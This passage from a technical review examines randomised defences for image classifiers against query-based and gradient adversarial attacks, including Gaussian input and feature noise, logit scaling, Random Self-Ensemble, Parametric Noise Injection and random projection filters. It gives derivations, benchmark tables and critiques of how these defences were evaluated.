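where v₁ and v₂ are independent draws. Suppose that u is also standard Gaussian and that f is close to linear near x, with a gradient of length G. The attacker's change then moves the margin by a typical τG, while the defender's noise adds an error with standard deviation √2σG to the difference. The error reverses the sign of the difference with probability

P(wrong sign) = (1/π) arctan(√2σ/τ)

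This is 4.5% when σ is a tenth of τ, 30% when they are equal, and 48% when σ is ten times τ. It never exceeds 50%, which would mean the attacker is guessing.

Attackers can respond by making larger changes. Qin and colleagues found that NES, a gradient-estimation attack, almost never failed on CIFAR-10 when σ and τ were both 0.01. But a larger τ makes the gradient estimate less accurate. On ImageNet, raising τ from 0.01 to 0.05 increased NES's failure rate from 5.1% to 22.8%.

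Their theory supports the idea that σ/τ matters but does not prove that the defence works. One theorem gives an upper bound on the number of queries an attack needs. This bound grows with σ/τ, but the attack may need far fewer queries. Another theorem gives an upper bound on the probability of a wrong sign, which limits how much the noise can help.

The same analysis gives an upper bound on the prediction bias. If the margin changes by at most L per unit of Euclidean distance, noise on an image with d pixel values shifts the average margin by at most σL√d. For CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.02, that is about 1.1L. The true shift may be much smaller, because the bound allows for noise that always pushes the margin in the worst direction.

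At σ = 0.02, clean accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.6% for a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 and from 74.9% to 73.0% for a 50-layer residual network on ImageNet. The table shows the share of attacks that failed within 10,000 queries, at a pixel limit of 0.05. Bandit is another gradient-estimation attack, and SignHunter searches for the sign of the gradient. For each attack, Qin and colleagues chose the size of the change and the number of averaged queries that worked best.

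| Attack | CIFAR-10, no noise | CIFAR-10, noise | ImageNet, no noise | ImageNet, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 1% | 5.0% | 0% | 24.5% |
| Bandit | 3% | 47.8% | 2% | 53.6% |
| SignHunter | 3% | 22.6% | 3% | 31.4% |
| Square Attack | 2% | 11.6% | 0% | 10.1% |

Against Square Attack on CIFAR-10, the defender gave up 3 points of clean accuracy to stop about 10% more attacks.

Qin and colleagues conclude that averaging several queries gives the attacker only a limited advantage, but this holds only for some attacks. Averaging leaves fewer queries for more steps, and with a fixed budget of 10,000 queries on ImageNet, NES failed slightly more often when it averaged ten queries than when it used one (78.1% against 76.2%). Square Attack did benefit from averaging on CIFAR-10, where its failure rate fell from 30.1% with single queries to 16.2% with averages of five and 12.1% with averages of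 ten.

Noise, like activation pruning, lowered clean accuracy less in an adversarially trained network than in an ordinary one. On CIFAR-10, noise with σ = 0.05 lowered the adversarially trained network's clean accuracy from 89.5% to 87.4% and raised Square Attack's failure rate from 49.9% to 73.0%. The ordinary network lost more clean accuracy with less than half as much noise.

### Noise on hidden features

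In *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023) move the noise inside the network. The defender adds fresh Gaussian noise to the outputs of one or more chosen layers at every query.

The chance of misleading the attacker now depends on two gradients of the margin. Let Gₓ be the length of its gradient with respect to the image, and Gₕ the length of its gradient with respect to the noisy layer's output. The linear calculation then gives

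P(wrong sign) = (1/π) arctan(√2σGₕ / (τGₓ))

Nguyen and colleagues' theorem depends on the noise and the gradients in the same way. In a 19-layer VGG network on CIFAR-10, they found that Gₕ/Gₓ rose after one gradient step towards an adversarial example, so the noise may mislead the attacker more as the attack proceeds.

The analysis assumes that the noise is small enough to leave the network's mean output unchanged, which makes the prediction bias zero. This holds only approximately in a nonlinear network, but the measured clean accuracies include any loss that the bias causes.

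### Which images the noise costs

The same linear approximation predicts which clean images the noise will misclassify. For an image with margin m, noise on a hidden layer changes the margin by a random amount with standard deviation σGₕ, so

P(a single draw is correct) ≈ Φ(m / (σGₕ))

This is the earlier error formula with b = 0 and s = σGₕ. Images with the smallest m/Gₕ are the ones at risk. They may have a small margin, a steep gradient at the noisy layer, or both.

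The best layer for the noise is one where the images with steep gradients also have large margins. There the noise changes the scores most on images that can tolerate it. If the images with steep gradients have small margins, the noise causes the network to misclassify them and adds little protection for the rest.

Suppose image A has a margin of 1 and image B has a margin of 4. The gradient with respect to the pixels has length 2 for both images, but at a hidden layer it has length 1 for A and 4 for B. The attacker's changes typically move the margin by 0.5. Each noise level below gives an average clean accuracy of 98.9%.

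| Place of the noise | σ | Noise in the margin, A and B | Clean accuracy, A and B | Wrong signs, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.25 | 0.50, 0.50 | 97.7%, 100% | 30%, 30% |
| Hidden layer | 0.44 | 0.44, 1.76 | 98.9%, 98.9% | 28%, 44% |

Moving the noise to the hidden layer makes little difference to the protection of A but greatly improves the protection of B, without lowering average clean accuracy.

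Nguyen and colleagues tested this idea on the VGG network. For each layer, they estimated the noise level that would lower clean accuracy by 1% and multiplied it by the gradient lengths of the images. The product was similar for the first few layers and the image, and higher for deeper layers.

### Results at matched clean accuracy

They then compared noise on the image with noise on hidden features, tuning both to lose about the same clean accuracy. The table shows accuracy after 10,000 queries at the setting they label as a drop of about 2%, though the actual drops range from 1.4 to 3.0 points. Each cell lists the result for image noise first, then hidden-feature noise. DeiT and ViT are transformer networks.

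| Network and dataset | Clean accuracy | Square Attack | NES | SignHunter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 78.5%, 78.4% | 39.8%, 41.5% | 41.5%, 40.6% | 47.2%, 49.3% |
| VGG19, ImageNet | 71.4%, 71.2% | 17.8%, 22.2% | 11.5%, 28.4% | 27.1%, 32.8% |
| DeiT, ImageNet | 79.6%, 79.8% | 66.0%, 69.0% | 67.1%, 65.3% | 64.3%, 64.3% |
| ViT, ImageNet | 77.1%, 77.2% | 60.9%, 62.9% | 59.2%, 58.1% | 52.7%, 55.3% |
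| ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | 96.0%, 96.0% | 48.8%, 52.8% | 85.4%, 86.2% | 26.0%, 30.6% |
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 94.9%, 94.9% | 27.1%, 58.4% | 58.0%, 77.9% | 21.8%, 42.4% |
| DeiT, CIFAR-10 | 96.6%, 96.3% | 67.6%, 67.9% | 90.0%, 88.3% | 39.2%, 43.4% |
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 95.8%, 96.0% | 61.2%, 62.7% | 87.0%, 85.6% | 33.3%, 40.7% |

Without a defence, accuracy under Square Attack was at most 0.2% in all eight rows. Hidden-feature noise did better than image noise against Square Attack in every row, but usually by only 1 to 4 percentage points. Each experiment used 1,000 images, so chance could account for several of these differences. Image noise did better against NES in five of the eight rows. Hidden-feature noise had a large advantage only on VGG19, especially with CIFAR-10.

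When the defender accepted a larger drop in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, labelled as about 4%, image noise overtook hidden-feature noise under Square Attack for ResNet50 (54.8% against 53.4%) and DeiT (68.8% against 66.1%). Hidden-feature noise kept its lead for VGG19 (62.8% against 39.8%). On ImageNet, the setting labelled as 1% is poorly matched for VGG19 because hidden-feature noise lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 points and image noise by 1.0. That difference partly explains hidden-feature noise's lead of 21.6% to 6.9% under Square Attack.

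Averaging queries removed much of the protection. When Square Attack averaged ten queries at each step and used up to 10,000 queries in total, VGG19's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 3.2% with image noise and 23.1% with hidden-feature noise. ResNet50's accuracy fell to 13.3% and 21.1%, respectively.

The ranking reversed under SignFlip, an attack that uses only the predicted label. VGG19's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under this attack was 86.0% with image noise and 76.5% with hidden-feature noise, although clean accuracy was almost equal.

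### Changing the scores but not the class

Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, avoid the loss of clean accuracy altogether. For each query they draw one random number m from a uniform distribution between a and b and multiply all the logits by it:

z′ = m · z, with 0 < a < b

Since m is always positive and the same for every class, the order of the classes never changes. The defended network predicts the same class as the original in every draw, so its clean accuracy is identical.

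The logits have no prediction bias either, because their average over draws equals their value at the mean of m, but the probabilities are biased. Suppose the leading class of two is ahead by 1 logit, so its probability is 0.73 in the original network. With m between 0.5 and 10, its probability is 0.995 at the mean of m but 0.95 on average, so the bias is −0.045. The average is still well above 0.73, so the defence inflates the stated confidence considerably. On CIFAR-10, the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy rose from 2.7 to 4.0 percentage points.

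Dashtbani and colleagues tested a residual network with Square Attack at a pixel limit of 0.05, averaging 1, 5 or 10 queries at each of up to 1,000 steps. They also reran the two Gaussian defences.

| Defence | Clean accuracy lost (points) | Attack success, 1 query | 5 queries | 10 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit scaling, m from 0.5 to 10 | 0 | 40.5% | 50.5% | 55.5% |
| Logit scaling, m from 0.5 to 1,000 | 0 | 36.3% | 41.2% | 42.5% |
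| Image noise, σ = 0.02 | 3.44 | 57.0% | 67.2% | 74.2% |
| Hidden-feature noise, σ = 2.5 | 0.64 | 58.9% | 66.8% | 71.6% |

With 100 queries per average, the attack succeeded on 72% to 74% of images against logit scaling, depending on the range of m.

The size of the benefit is uncertain. In the main comparison, with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and up to 10,000 unaveraged queries, Square Attack succeeded on 59.9% of images for the narrow range of m and 43.1% for the wide one. On all 10,000 test images, both rates were almost 10 points higher, at 69.3% and 53.0%, which is more than sampling error can explain. The protection also shrinks against larger changes to the image. At a pixel limit of 0.1, the attack succeeded on 93.8% of images for the narrow range and 85.5% for the wide one.

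For the wide range, Square Attack's success rate was 44.5% after both 1,000 and 5,000 queries, and 46.2% after 10,000. Dashtbani and colleagues see this as a sign of genuine robustness, but the search may have stalled. If the attack stores the lowest margin it has seen, one draw with a very small m can produce a margin so low that later draws, with m in the hundreds, almost never go below it.

An attacker may be able to cancel m with one query, without averaging. Because m multiplies every logit, it cancels when the attacker subtracts the mean logit and divides by the length of the resulting vector. The correct class's lead in the rescaled logits still reaches zero exactly at the decision boundary, so the attacker can minimise that lead. If the service returns probabilities, the attacker can use their logarithms in the same way, unless a large m has rounded some probabilities to zero.

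Dashtbani and colleagues tested only averaging against their own defence, but they show that a tailored attack can be much more effective than a standard one against another defence, Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA). AAA alters the logits by a fixed rule so that the scores mislead the attacker about which direction to move. The standard Square Attack succeeded against AAA on 45.8% of images, while a version that reversed direction after ten unsuccessful steps succeeded on 81.4%.

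Logit scaling gives no protection against attacks that use only the predicted label, because it never changes the label. It also doesn't stop adversarial examples that an attacker makes with a substitute network or with full access to the weights, since any image that fools the original network also fools the defended one in every random draw.

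## Noise present during training, and the choice of its form

A network trained without noise may tolerate very little of it. In *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, adding noise with σ = 0.02 to the image and the feature maps only at test time reduced a classifier to random guessing. Training with the noise restored its clean accuracy. Raising σ to 0.07 made the network more robust but less accurate on clean images. Qin and colleagues lost only 2 or 3 points of accuracy with σ = 0.02, but they added noise only to the image, and noise added at every layer accumulates.

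### What training does to the shift

With the noise on, training looks for weights that minimise the loss averaged over both images and draws. For a numerical target y and squared error, the average over draws on one image is exactly

E[(f(x, ω) − y)²] = (f₀ + b − y)² + s²

where f₀ is the output at mean noise, b is the prediction bias and s is the standard deviation between draws. The first term is zero when f₀ = y − b. Training can therefore cancel the harm done by the bias while leaving the bias itself in place. The network at mean noise is then wrong by exactly −b, and the noise corrects it.

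For small independent noise, the second-order expansion turns this into

(f₀ − y)² + σ²(f₀ − y) tr(H) + σ²‖∇f‖²

where ∇f and H are the gradient and second derivatives of the output with respect to the noise. The middle term contains the bias, since b ≈ σ²tr(H)/2, but it vanishes once f₀ is close to y. The last term remains and penalises steep slopes. Noise in training thus favours weights for which small disturbances hardly change the output, and it puts little direct pressure on the curvature that causes the bias.

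How much of the harm training can cancel depends on how the shift varies between images. For example, suppose a ReLU unit with σ = 1 should output 0 on one image (z = 0) and 1 on another (z = 1). The noise raises its mean output by 0.399 on the first and 0.083 on the second. A trainable constant added to the output can remove the average of the two, 0.241, but it leaves errors of +0.158 and −0.158. Training can remove these only by changing weights that affect the two images differently, and the correction may not carry over to new images.

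In classification, training doesn't even aim for a bias of zero. With two classes and the usual cross-entropy loss, let p be the probability of the correct class at mean noise, b the shift in the margin and s the margin's standard deviation. For small noise, the average loss changes by about

−(1 − p)b + ½p(1 − p)s²

A positive b lowers the loss, so training favors noise that raises margins. The two coefficients are 0.5 and 0.125 at p = 0.5, but only 0.01 and 0.005 at p = 0.99. Training therefore responds most to shifts on images near the decision boundary or on the wrong side of it, where a shift can change the class, and responds little to shifts on images that the network already classifies with confidence.

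### Random Self-Ensemble

In *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* (2018), Liu, Cheng and colleagues proposed putting a noise layer before every convolution and keeping it on during both training and testing. Each training step draws fresh Gaussian noise and updates the weights with the resulting gradient. At test time the defender runs the network several times, adds up the class probabilities and picks the class with the largest total.

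Training minimises the average loss of single draws, while the defender uses the averaged probabilities. Jensen's inequality connects the two:

E[−ln p(ω)] ≥ −ln E[p(ω)]

where p(ω) is the probability of the correct class in one draw. If p is 0.9 in half the draws and 0.5 in the rest, the average loss is 0.399, and the loss of the averaged probability, 0.7, is 0.357. A low training loss therefore guarantees a low loss for the averaged prediction on the same images, whatever the prediction bias.

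Liu and colleagues also argue that noise in training limits the loss's Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which the loss can change. Their derivation is shaky because it replaces the trace of the loss's second derivatives, taken from the second-order expansion, with the Lipschitz constant. Second derivatives measure curvature, and a loss that rises steeply in a straight line has none. They also assume that the loss is convex in the noise, which is generally false for deep networks. The classification formula above supports the weaker claim that training penalises the slope of the margin through s², and that this penalty fades as p approaches 1.

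They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a 16-layer VGG network, using noise with σ = 0.2 on the image and σ = 0.1 before the other convolutions, and 50 noise draws per prediction. They used a Carlini–Wagner attack adapted to the randomness. Its constant c sets the weight on fooling the network relative to keeping the change to the image small.

| c | Accuracy without defence | Accuracy with Random Self-Ensemble |
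|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 30.4% | 90.0% |
| 0.03 | 8.9% | 86.1% |
| 0.06 | 5.1% | 79.4% |
| 0.1 | 3.6% | 67.2% |
| 0.2 | 2.2% | 34.8% |

An image counts as correct in this table only if the network also classified it correctly before the attack, so clean accuracy with the defence must have been at least 90%, compared with about 92% for the undefended network. When Liu and colleagues added noise only at test time, clean accuracy was about 20%. When they trained with noise and switched it off for testing, accuracy under weak attacks was lower than with the noise left on. This would be expected if the weights had come to depend on the shift, though losing the average over many draws could also contribute.

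Averaging 50 draws was about 8 percentage points more accurate than using a single draw under weak attacks. It was less accurate than a single draw under very strong attacks, as expected once an attack has made the mean margin negative.

The noise levels do not transfer well to other networks. Wang and colleagues tried the same pair, 0.2 and 0.1, on a smaller CIFAR-10 network, and accuracy dropped from 79.2% without the defense to 60%. They reduced both levels tenfold. The drop may be partly because a given σ disturbs a network more when its activations are smaller. The robustness in the table may not transfer to other attacks either. Eustratiadis and colleagues list 87.5% clean accuracy but only 40.0% under PGD for Random Self-Ensemble on a ResNeXt network.

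### Parametric Noise Injection

Choosing a noise level for every layer by hand is slow. Rakin and colleagues' Parametric Noise Injection learns these levels during training. By default, it applies noise to the weights, and each layer's noise level is its own α times the spread of its weights. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) later examined versions with a separate α for each channel or each weight.

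The noise scales with the spread of the weights, so training can weaken it relative to the weights only by reducing α. If σ were fixed, training could do this just by enlarging the weights.

The training objective mixes clean and attacked images equally:

½ L(clean image) + ½ L(attacked image)

Training uses PGD attacks on the noisy network. Trained this way, a 20-layer CIFAR-10 network reached 84.9% clean accuracy and 45.9% accuracy under seven-step PGD with a perturbation limit of 8/255. Adversarial training without noise reached about 39.1% under the same attack. The noise appeared to raise both clean and robust accuracy.

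Rakin and colleagues treat such a result as evidence that the noise regularises the network and does not merely confuse the attacker. If a defence raises robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy, they suspect misleading gradients. This test is weak because adversarial training itself usually lowers clean accuracy, and noise that misleads an attack need not lower it at all, as random logit scaling shows.

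More usefully, their supplement compares MNIST accuracy with the noise on and off at test time, for three placements of the noise.

| Placement | Clean, noise on | Clean, noise off | PGD, noise on | PGD, noise off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 98.59% | 98.60% | 94.99% | 93.81% |
| Activations | 98.67% | 98.83% | 94.65% | 94.55% |
| Both | 98.83% | 98.53% | 94.75% | 94.15% |

If the results with and without noise come from the same trained networks, as Rakin and colleagues seem to intend, comparing them is close to the measurement needed for prediction bias. Turning the noise on changed clean accuracy by between −0.16 and +0.30 points, or at most 30 of 10,000 images. It raised accuracy under PGD by no more than 1.2 points, and ordinary adversarial training did about as well, at 94.75%. But MNIST is an easy dataset, so these small differences are weak evidence about CIFAR-10.

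### Why trained noise shrinks

When Rakin and colleagues trained α without adversarial training, it fell from its starting value of 0.25 to below 0.01 in every layer. The second-order expansion shows why. Let T be the trace of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the noise, averaged over images. Noise of level σ then adds about ½σ²T to the loss, and the gradient with respect to σ is σT. A gradient step with learning rate r therefore gives

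new σ = σ(1 − rT)

If rT stays constant at 0.001, 5,000 steps reduce σ from 0.25 to about 0.002. At σ = 0 the gradient is zero, so in this approximation σ stays at zero.

The argument needs T to be positive. For noise on the weights, this holds when training has reached a minimum, since the loss there can't curve downward in any direction. It also holds for any network whose scores depend linearly on the noise, because cross-entropy is a convex function of the scores. In other cases, a helpful bias can outweigh the harm from the spread, so shrinking is strongly favored but not guaranteed. Weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero, would strengthen this tendency, but Rakin and colleagues exempt α from it.

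Adversarial training counteracts the shrinking, but only in some layers. In Rakin and colleagues' network, α ended between 0.049 and 0.771 in the first five of the 20 layers and below 0.01 in 12 others. It ended above its starting value in only one layer. They explain the surviving noise as a balance, because too large an α harms accuracy and too small a value provides no regularisation. This leaves open why gradient descent would respond to the missing regularisation.

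A more specific explanation is that PGD moves an image towards a peak of the loss, and averaging over noise lowers peaks. Noise that acts like a perturbation of the image would then reduce the loss on attacked images, so gradient descent would tend to keep it. Noise in the first layers acts most like noise on the image, and those are the layers where it remained after training. This explanation is only partial, because the limit on perturbation size often stops an attack before it reaches a peak.

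The noise also has to be on while the attack generates the training images. When Rakin and colleagues switched it off for that step, α rose to 5.856 in one layer and stayed at or below 0.006 in all the others. Clean accuracy was 71.0%, and accuracy under PGD was 18.1%. They suspect that exploding gradients were the cause.

Jeddi, Shafiee and colleagues (2020), in *Learn2Perturb*, objected that the noise in Parametric Noise Injection still declines during adversarial training. Their method adds noise to the activations, with a separate trainable σ for each element. Training alternates between updating the weights with the noise levels fixed and updating the noise levels with the weights fixed. To keep the noise from vanishing, they add this term to the loss:

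−γ√σ / τ

where γ is a constant and τ is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … up to the current epoch (one pass through the training images). The upward push on σ from this term grows without limit as σ approaches zero, so zero is no longer a resting point. Balancing it against the gradient σT gives

σ = (γ / (2τT))^(2/3)

The noise settles at a higher level where the loss is less sensitive to it. After 100 epochs τ is about 5.2, so if T hasn't changed, the balance point is a third of its first-epoch value. Jeddi and colleagues also impose a minimum value on σ, and work on constrained random weights extends this idea.

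On CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer residual network, they reported 85.3% clean accuracy and 56.1% accuracy under PGD, compared with 87.2% and 49.4% for Parametric Noise Injection. Preserving the noise lowered clean accuracy by 1.9 points and raised accuracy under PGD by 6.6 points, though this gain may not be real if the attack handled the extra noise poorly. A network can also keep its σ but lose the protection if training makes its later layers insensitive to the noise.

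### Random projection filters

The loss of accuracy that noise causes on clean images depends on how the noise variance is distributed across directions, as well as on the total variance. Suppose the total variance is 2 and the margin changes only along the first of two noise directions, with slope 1. Splitting the variance equally gives the margin a variance of 1, while putting 0.2 in the first direction and 1.8 in the second gives it a variance of 0.2. Several defences are designed to find noise that disturbs an attack more than it disturbs the classification of clean images.

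In *Adversarial Robustness via Random Projection Filters* (2023), Dong and Xu proposed replacing some of a convolutional layer's filters with random ones. A convolutional filter is a small grid of weights that slides across the image and produces one channel of output. In a layer with N filters of width r, they draw the weights of Nᵣ filters from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/r², and redraw them for each run. Adversarial training sets the network's remaining weights. During training, the attack and the weight update use different draws.

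Random projections roughly preserve distances, so replacing a filter with random numbers is less destructive than it sounds. For a single image patch, the average squared response of 48 random filters estimates the patch's squared length with a relative standard deviation of √(2/48), or about 20%. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma extends this to the distances between many points.

Dong and Xu prove a version for layers that mix random and trained filters. For two inputs x and y, it gives conditions under which

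|(1/N) Σₗ ⟨Fₗ∗x, Fₗ∗y⟩ − ⟨x, y⟩| < ε

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here Fₗ∗x is the output of filter l, and ⟨·,·⟩ is the inner product, the sum of products of matching entries. One of the two cases in the theorem requires

Nᵣ > N(1 − ε/D) + (K/D) ln(2Cn²/δ)

where n is the width of the input and C is an unspecified constant. D grows with the average input value and the average trained weight, and K grows with the lengths of the image patches and the trained filters. Smaller trained filters can reduce K and thus the number of random filters required. This motivated the stronger weight decay that Dong and Xu apply to the trained filters in that layer.

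The theorem assumes that the trained filters have the same variance as the random ones and that the layer's inputs are Gaussian. Dong and Xu justify the Gaussian assumption by the batch normalization before most layers, but they use random filters in the first layer, which receives the image. Because the constants are unspecified, a defender can't use the theorem to determine how many filters to replace.

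Preserving distances within each draw doesn't make the outputs consistent across draws. Reversing the sign of every filter leaves all the inner products unchanged but reverses every output channel, and both versions are equally likely if all the filters are random. The next layer has fixed weights and has to work with both. The theorem therefore can't guarantee good clean accuracy, which depends on whether the later layers learn to use features that persist across draws.

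The experiments used an 18-layer residual network whose first layer has 64 filters. With 75% of these filters random, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 83.8%, and accuracy under 20 steps of PGD was 61.3%, compared with 58.3% under PGD when 10% were random. With every filter random, clean accuracy was still 73.6%, so the later layers can classify many images from features that change completely between runs.

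Adversarial training without noise reached 52.2% under the same attack. The first six or so random filters therefore account for about 6 of the 9 points gained at 75%, though a difference in weight decay may explain part of that gain. The fall in clean accuracy at 100% doesn't follow from the theorem, which sets only a minimum number of random filters.

Placement mattered at least as much as the share. Random filters throughout the first block of layers lowered clean accuracy to 73.8% and accuracy under PGD to 53.8%, which is worse on both measures than using them in the first layer alone. Dong and Xu also compared their method with ordinary noise, and trained every network adversarially:

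| Defence, CIFAR-10 | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 81.8% | 52.2% | 47.7% |
| Additive noise | 81.2% | 57.6% | 62.3% |
| Multiplicative noise | 83.2% | 59.5% | 63.8% |
| Random filters, 75% | 83.8% | 61.3% | 64.4% |

On CIFAR-100, random filters had a larger lead. They reached 56.9% clean and 37.4% under PGD, against 54.5% and 32.6% for multiplicative noise.

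AutoAttack should be at least as strong as PGD, and it is against the network without noise, but in the last column of the table it appears weaker against all three random networks. It probably stops at the first altered image that the network misclassifies under the current noise draw, and the network often classifies that image correctly under the fresh draw used for testing. Dong and Xu describe no averaging of gradients over draws, so their figures are best read as accuracy against an attacker who largely ignores the randomness.

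Prediction bias, as usually defined, is almost meaningless for this defence. The random weights have mean zero, so holding them at their mean switches off three quarters of the first layer's channels and produces a network that never occurred during training. A better way to study the loss of clean accuracy is to compare single-draw accuracy with averaged accuracy, and both with the accuracy of a network whose random filters stay fixed throughout training and testing.

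### Random switching between trained blocks

Holding the noise at its mean is just as uninformative for random switching. But random switching avoids one source of errors on clean inputs because every path is trained to classify well, whereas each draw of Gaussian noise or dropout produces a degraded copy of one network.

Wang and colleagues train the blocks from the bottom up. For a network with two switching blocks and 30 alternatives in each, the procedure is:

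1. Train 30 complete networks from different random starting weights.
2. Keep the lower part of each as one alternative for the first block, and freeze it.
3. Train 30 new upper parts, one at a time, while the first block switches at random among its frozen alternatives.

Each upper part thus learns to accept features from any of the 30 lower parts. The defender stores 60 blocks and gets 900 paths through the network.

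The number of switching blocks acts like a noise level. With five alternatives per block and about the same total number of weights, networks with one, two and three blocks had clean accuracies of 78.8%, 78.7% and 74.9%. A version of PGD with a different loss, limited to 8/255, succeeded on 85.5%, 81.2% and 65.9% of images. Adding the second block lowered clean accuracy by only 0.1 points, while adding the third lowered it by almost 4. Against attacks limited to 2/255, the three-block network was slightly less robust than the two-block one.

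Random switching chooses from a finite set of paths, so an attacker with enough computing power could compute the exact average gradient over all 900 paths instead of estimating it from samples. Wang and colleagues averaged 10 draws per step because they saw no significant gain from more.

### Noise with a learned covariance

Training can also adjust the covariance matrix of Gaussian noise, so that some combinations of activations vary more than others. Eustratiadis and colleagues learn such a matrix, Σ, for the noise before the last layer. They keep the noise from shrinking to zero by rewarding its entropy, ½ ln det(2πeΣ).

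The second-order expansion shows where this reward alone would put the noise. If the loss has second derivatives H with respect to the noise and the reward has weight λ, training minimises ½tr(HΣ) − ½λ ln det Σ, and the solution is

Σ = λH⁻¹

Training makes the noise larger in directions where the loss is flatter. With λ = 1, a direction with curvature 4 gets a standard deviation of 0.5, and one with curvature ¼ gets 2. This keeps the clean loss low, but some of the noise may have no effect. The last layer takes 32 features and produces 10 class scores, so at least 22 directions don't affect any score. Training can raise the entropy reward by increasing noise in those directions without hindering an attacker.

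They therefore add a second reward, the sum of ln(wᵢᵀΣwᵢ) over the weight vectors wᵢ of the classes, which directs the noise towards combinations of features that do affect the scores. This is the variance that tightens their bound on the accuracy gap. The two rewards gave these results on CIFAR-10, under PGD with gradients averaged over 50 draws:

| Covariance | Reward | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
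| Diagonal | Entropy | 83.8% | 15.7% |
| Diagonal | Alignment with weights | 84.0% | 18.0% |
| Full | Entropy | 81.5% | 54.0% |
| Full | Alignment with weights | 82.8% | 47.9% |
| Full | Both | 84.4% | 72.0% |

A diagonal matrix gives each feature its own independent noise, while a full matrix also allows correlations. The full matrices did much better on CIFAR-10, but on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the alignment reward gave 22.7% with a diagonal matrix and 21.5% with a full one. Eustratiadis and colleagues didn't report results for a diagonal matrix with both rewards, so we can't attribute the 72.0% to the correlations alone.

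Another of their results adds to the doubt about the 72.0% figure. When they trained the full model adversarially, its accuracy under PGD fell to 31.7%. Adversarial training prepares a network for exactly this attack, and Dong and Xu reached 52.2% with it on a similar network without noise. The fall would be very surprising if 72.0% measured real robustness. A simpler explanation is that the attack failed on the original model for some reason other than robustness, and worked better after adversarial training had changed the gradients.

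### Noise shaped by attacks

*Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, from June 2026, computes the covariance directly instead of learning it by gradient descent. The work starts from the observation that neurons in the brain's cortex respond variably to the same stimulus. Its main experiments use a small network with three convolutional layers and three fully connected ones, trained on Fashion-MNIST. The procedure is:

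1. Train the network normally.
2. Attack the training images and record how the attack changes the activations of one layer, usually the second.
3. Compute the covariance matrix of these changes and scale it to a chosen variance per activation.
4. Add Gaussian noise with this covariance to the layer, freeze the weights up to that point and retrain the later layers on clean images for 10 epochs.

For comparison, the experiments include a diagonal version of the matrix and an identity matrix, which gives every activation independent noise of the same size. All three matrices give the same average variance. Each result is a mean over 10 training runs.

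The paper's text and results table disagree on accuracy under AutoPGD, one of the gradient attacks in AutoAttack. At ε = 0.166, the text gives 0.55 with full-covariance noise, 0.34 with diagonal, 0.24 with identity and 0 without noise. At ε = 0.16, an almost identical perturbation limit, the table lists 0.33, 0.08, 0.04 and 0. The text's figures probably belong to ε = 0.10, because the text also gives 0.55 for full covariance at that limit, and a separate experiment there found 0.54, 0.37 and 0.26 for the three kinds of noise. The ranking is the same either way, but robustness at the larger limit is much lower than the text implies.

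Under Square Attack at ε = 0.16, accuracy was 0.75 with full covariance, 0.71 with diagonal, 0.59 with identity and 0.06 without noise. The correlations added only 4 points over diagonal noise, compared with 25 under AutoPGD. All three forms of noise still raised accuracy by at least 53 points, as expected when a query-only attacker has to compare noisy scores.

The evidence that the correlations help is weaker than these comparisons suggest, because kinds of noise with the same average variance can disturb the classifier by different amounts. Suppose a layer has 100 activations with an average variance of 2, and the margin depends only on one direction, with slope 1. Identity noise gives the margin a variance of 2. If a full covariance puts a tenth of the total variance into that direction, the margin's variance is 20. Attacks change activations in directions that affect the class, so a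 covariance built from attacks probably concentrates noise there. Consistent with this, full-covariance noise from attacks led to a clearly higher loss during retraining than the other two kinds. A fairer test would tune each kind of noise to the same clean accuracy.

Clean accuracy fell as the noise grew, whichever kind of image change was used to set the noise covariance. The paper plots these losses but does not tabulate them. It acknowledges that they suggest the noise's shape is not yet ideal, since ideal noise would vary least in the direction that crosses the decision boundary.

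The covariance doesn't need to come from attacks. With a covariance derived from images with added Gaussian noise, accuracy under AutoPGD was 0.69 at ε = 0.04 and 0.33 at ε = 0.18, compared with 0.72 and 0.25 for the attack-based covariance. To first order, noise with the Gaussian-derived covariance affects the second layer as Gaussian noise on the image would, so part of the benefit may be the familiar effect of image noise, applied one or two layers later. Gaussian noise on the image itself did about as well as full-covariance noise against weak and moderate attacks, but worse against strong ones.

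The best noise shape also depends on the layer. With noise in the first layer and ε = 0.10, diagonal noise scored 0.56 under AutoPGD, identity noise 0.50 and full-covariance noise 0.49. Under ordinary PGD at the same ε, adversarial training did better than any of the noise shapes, scoring 0.74 against 0.57 for full-covariance noise in the second layer.

The paper doesn't mention averaging gradients over noise draws. If AutoPGD used one draw per gradient, the noise could distort both the gradient and the step size, which the attack sets according to whether the measured loss has improved. Noise that disturbs the margin more would then make the attack look weaker even if the network were just as vulnerable. The advantage of full-covariance noise over identity noise is the result most likely to be affected, because full-covariance noise probably disturbs the margin most.

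## Setting the noise level between two bounds: constrained trainable random weights

Gradient descent tends to shrink trainable noise towards zero, so a defender who wants to keep the noise needs a lower bound on its level, σ. An upper bound would help too, because too much noise ruins clean accuracy. In *Adversarial Robustness through Random Weight Sampling*, Ma and colleagues try to derive both bounds from theory instead of finding σ by trial and error, and they call the method constrained trainable random weights (CTRW). The lower bound should make the gradients of two weight draws differ, and the upper bound should keep their outputs close together.

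With CTRW, an 18-layer residual network reached 83.69% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 69.48% under 20 steps of PGD. The same network with adversarial training alone reached 81.84% and 52.16%. The gap between clean and PGD accuracy fell from 29.7 to 14.2 points. Neither proof supports its bound in a useful form. Robust accuracy was also well below 69% in the group's own further tests.

### The layer and its training

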